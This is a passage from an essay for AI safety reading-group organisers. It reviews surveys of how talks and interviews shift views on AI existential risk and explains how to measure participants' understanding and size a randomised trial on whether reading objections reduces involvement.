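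One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both within an hour. Participants who are asked only once, at the end of a session, could easily still be changing their minds.

When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. One conversation can therefore stay with people, but these figures don't measure how many researchers became more worried, how many became less worried, or how many would have changed their views without the interview. Gates also tended not to ask researchers who rejected the arguments whether they would work on the problem, so the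 proportion who were potentially interested (13 out of 55) probably overstates the interest among all 97.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. An organiser should therefore also ask participants at the start what they have already read, because even an experienced programmer may be new to these ideas.

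The most recent study comes closest to a session with objections. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, including that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier designs would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

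The audience's mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Most of the audience (61%) gave the same answer both times. Estimates moved most among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject.

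| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The drop among experts comes from only two people. The rise among newcomers is better evidence that a session in which someone raises objections and a capable advocate answers them can leave people more worried. This may reassure organisers who fear that any mention of objections will put newcomers off. But nobody heard the talk without the counterarguments, so the study can't show whether they strengthened or weakened the talk's effect. It also had no follow-up, and one of its two authors was the speaker.

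Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares see the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But the link could equally come from watching a practised speaker answer every question, which would raise confidence whether or not he was right. To tell these two explanations apart, they would have had to ask people to explain the arguments.

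### What a group can measure

A group can learn a good deal from four measures without running a trial. Participants should answer anonymously, using a code word they make up so that the organiser can match their answers over time.

The easiest approach is to ask participants before the course, after it and six months later how likely they think each premise is. They should estimate the chance of premise 1, then the chance of premise 2 if premise 1 is true, and then the chance of premise 3 if the first two are true. A participant might start with 60%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 15%, and finish with 90%, 40% and 40%, which multiply to about 14%. Asking only for an overall estimate would suggest that the course had no effect, although this person changed their mind about all three premises. Premise 4 needs a separate question, such as how far additional work could lower the risk.

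Exact percentages are better than ranges, because moving up one range in the Harvard survey could mean a change of 5 points or 20. Scales can also miss increases when participants start near the top. An analysis of a 2025 effective altruism summer course found almost no change in agreement with one of the movement's main ideas, but participants had started at about 6 out of 7. Asking for estimates beforehand could influence the answers afterwards, though Alexander asked only half his readers beforehand and found that both halves changed in the same way.

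Changes in these estimates don't show whether anyone understood the arguments. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter test, the ideological Turing test. A person passes if they can state an opponent's view so well that judges can't distinguish them from someone who holds it. In a reading group, each participant could spend ten minutes writing roughly 150 words as someone who believes that AI will change society only slowly. The organiser would then mix these with short statements by people who do believe it and ask two or three other believers to guess which are sincere. If the judges do no better than chance, the participants have passed. Participants should write during the session and without AI tools, since a chatbot could probably pass the test for them.

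This test is harder than the summaries in the forecasting project, where the researchers compared the lists themselves. Participants should also take it in the other direction, writing as someone who is worried about AI. A sceptic who can't do this may be rejecting an argument they haven't understood, and a believer who can't is probably deferring to other people.

A few months after the course, the organiser can test whether participants can handle new arguments by sending them two short critical essays that the course didn't use, one strong and one weak. A sceptic and a worried researcher should agree beforehand on which is which. Participants say which premise each essay attacks and how much the essay should change a reasonable person's mind. A participant who has understood the dispute should rate the strong essay higher. Someone who has merely learned to resist criticism will dismiss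 both, and someone who is easily swayed may accept both.

The hardest thing to find out is why people leave. At the first session, an organiser can ask everyone for permission to send them one question if they stop coming, and have someone outside the group send it. The question should offer ordinary reasons, such as exams or a clash with work, alongside reasons to do with the course. A free-text box lets someone like Hawking's Alice explain that nobody answered her objection. Many people still won't reply, so the organiser should report how many didn't and not treat the answers as typical.

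Groups already collect attendance and career figures, but these are hard to interpret. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* defines "highly engaged" participants as those who missed at most one session, which the organisers admit is a poor guide to their eventual impact. Career figures don't show how many people moved into AI safety because of a course. When BlueDot Impact followed up people from its 2022 alignment course, which had made 342 offers, the share working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%, an increase of 105 people. But the course was probably directly responsible for only about 20 of them. Most of the others had already been interested and might have found such work anyway.

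### An illustrative trial

Suppose an organiser runs a trial to find out whether reading objections reduces the share of participants who are still involved six months later. Some participants read objections, while the others spend the same time on more texts that argue for concern. Suppose 40% of those who don't read objections stay involved, and the organiser wants to be able to detect a fall to 30% among those who read them. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

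Chance alone could produce a gap between the arms, so the organiser has to set two error rates. Testing at the 5% level means that if objections make no difference, the trial will wrongly report one 5% of the time. Having 80% power means that if objections really do reduce involvement from 40% to 30%, the trial will detect it 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of people in each arm is then:

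(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual outcomes vary, and the last bracket is the square of the difference the organiser wants to detect.

This formula treats participants as independent, but members of the same reading group aren't. An excellent facilitator may keep all six members involved, or one unpleasant argument may drive away four. The intra-group correlation measures how much more alike members of the same group are than members of different groups. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike, to 1, when everyone in a group does the same thing. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the number of people needed. For groups of equal size, it is 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation. With groups of six and a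 correlation of 0.05, that is 1 + 5 × 0.05, or 1.25. The trial then needs about 441 people in each arm, or 74 groups per arm.

Six is a realistic size, since *Introductory fellowship*, a wiki entry about similar effective altruism courses, gives a range of three to ten. The correlation is a guess. The table shows how the answer changes with different assumptions.

| Fall to detect | Group size | Correlation | Design effect | People per arm | Groups per arm |
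|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 30% | 6 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 441 | 74 |
| 40% to 30% | 8 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 477 | 60 |
| 40% to 30% | 6 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 530 | 89 |
| 40% to 35% | 6 | 0.05 | 1.25 | about 1,830 | just over 300 |

The last row may be the most relevant because, in the persuasion experiments, leaving objections unanswered reduced the share of people persuaded by about five in a hundred on average. If the effect on involvement is about that size, a trial would have to be four times as large to detect it.

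No single campus could run even the smaller version. The 2022 programme at Harvard and MIT had about 130 people in 13 groups of ten. If objections reduced involvement from 40% to 30%, a trial of that size would detect the drop only about one time in six. The measured gap would have to be about 20 points to be statistically significant, twice the true figure, so a small trial that did report a drop would exaggerate it. A null result would also be weak evidence that objections have no effect. One comparison of people who did and didn't attend effective altruism conferences found no significant differences, but a commenter pointed out that it was far too small to detect the differences one might expect.

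BlueDot could run the smaller version. It has averaged roughly 2,500 participants a year across all its courses since 2022, so enrolling 900 would take four or five months. It also forms many online groups from one pool of applicants, so random assignment would be easy. Strangers on video calls are less likely than friends on a campus to tell participants in the other arm about the objections. The main drawback is that BlueDot's applicants tend to be partly persuaded already, so the results might not apply to students with little prior interest in AI safety.

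A network of student groups could answer the question for campuses. If each university ran four groups of six each term, the study would need 37 universities for one term or 19 for two. An organisation that supports student groups, such as Kairos, might be able to coordinate this. All the groups would have to use the same two syllabuses, and the network would have to define "staying involved" in advance, because attending an event, applying to another programme and working in the field are very different outcomes.

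Both versions of the course should be the same length. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, down from 71% in the previous round, and suspects that an added week caused the drop. If a trial added a week of objections to only one version, it couldn't separate the effect of the objections from the effect of a longer course. The organisers should also count everyone they assigned to each version, including those who left after one session, because the objections may have caused them to leave.

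Measuring understanding takes fewer people than measuring involvement. If including objections raised test scores by half a standard deviation, a trial would need about 79 people in each arm, or 14 reading groups of six, on the same assumptions. Three or four large student groups could run that trial in a year, and it would be a sensible place to start.

### Why lower involvement is ambiguous

Suppose the large trial takes place and involvement does fall from 40% to 30%. The ten missing people in every hundred may have left for different reasons. Some may have lost motivation because the arguments confused them or because they thought they had to settle every question before acting. Others may have understood the case, rejected one of its premises and decided to do something else. An organiser who cares mostly about recruitment might count both groups as failures, but a course that aims to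 support informed choice has failed only the first group.

Combining the measures can help separate these explanations. Someone who has made an informed refusal should have lowered their estimate of a particular premise, give a reason that fits, and still be able to summarize the worried view well enough that people who hold it would accept the summary. Someone who has only lost motivation may give the same estimates as before, or may have lowered them all without being able to say why. The table shows two invented results with the same fall in involvement.

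| Out of 100 participants | Without objections | With objections, mostly informed refusal | With objections, mostly lost motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay involved | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Leave and can explain which premise they reject | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Leave for other reasons | 48 | 46 | 56 |

In the middle column, the number of informed refusals doubles and slightly fewer people leave for other reasons. In the last column, most of the additional people who leave can't say what they disagree with. In that case, the organiser could change how facilitators handle uncertainty.

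People who leave because they lost interest may later say they rejected a premise, since that sounds more respectable. Asking for estimates every week or two helps, because a real change of mind should usually show up before the person leaves. The later test with a strong and a weak essay also helps, although people who have left are the least likely to take it.

The organiser should also test the people who stay. Suppose 10 of the 40 who stay in the one-sided arm can state a serious objection accurately, compared with 20 of the 30 who stay in the arm that includes objections. The second arm then has ten fewer members but twice as many who understand what critics say about the work they are considering.

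Objections can change who stays involved without changing how many people do. If they persuade five sceptics to stay and lead five others to leave, involvement will still be 40% in both arms. Recording each person's starting estimates can show who left.

None of these measures can show that an informed refusal is correct. A participant may understand both sides fully and still reject a true premise, so an organiser who is confident in the case will count some informed refusals as losses.
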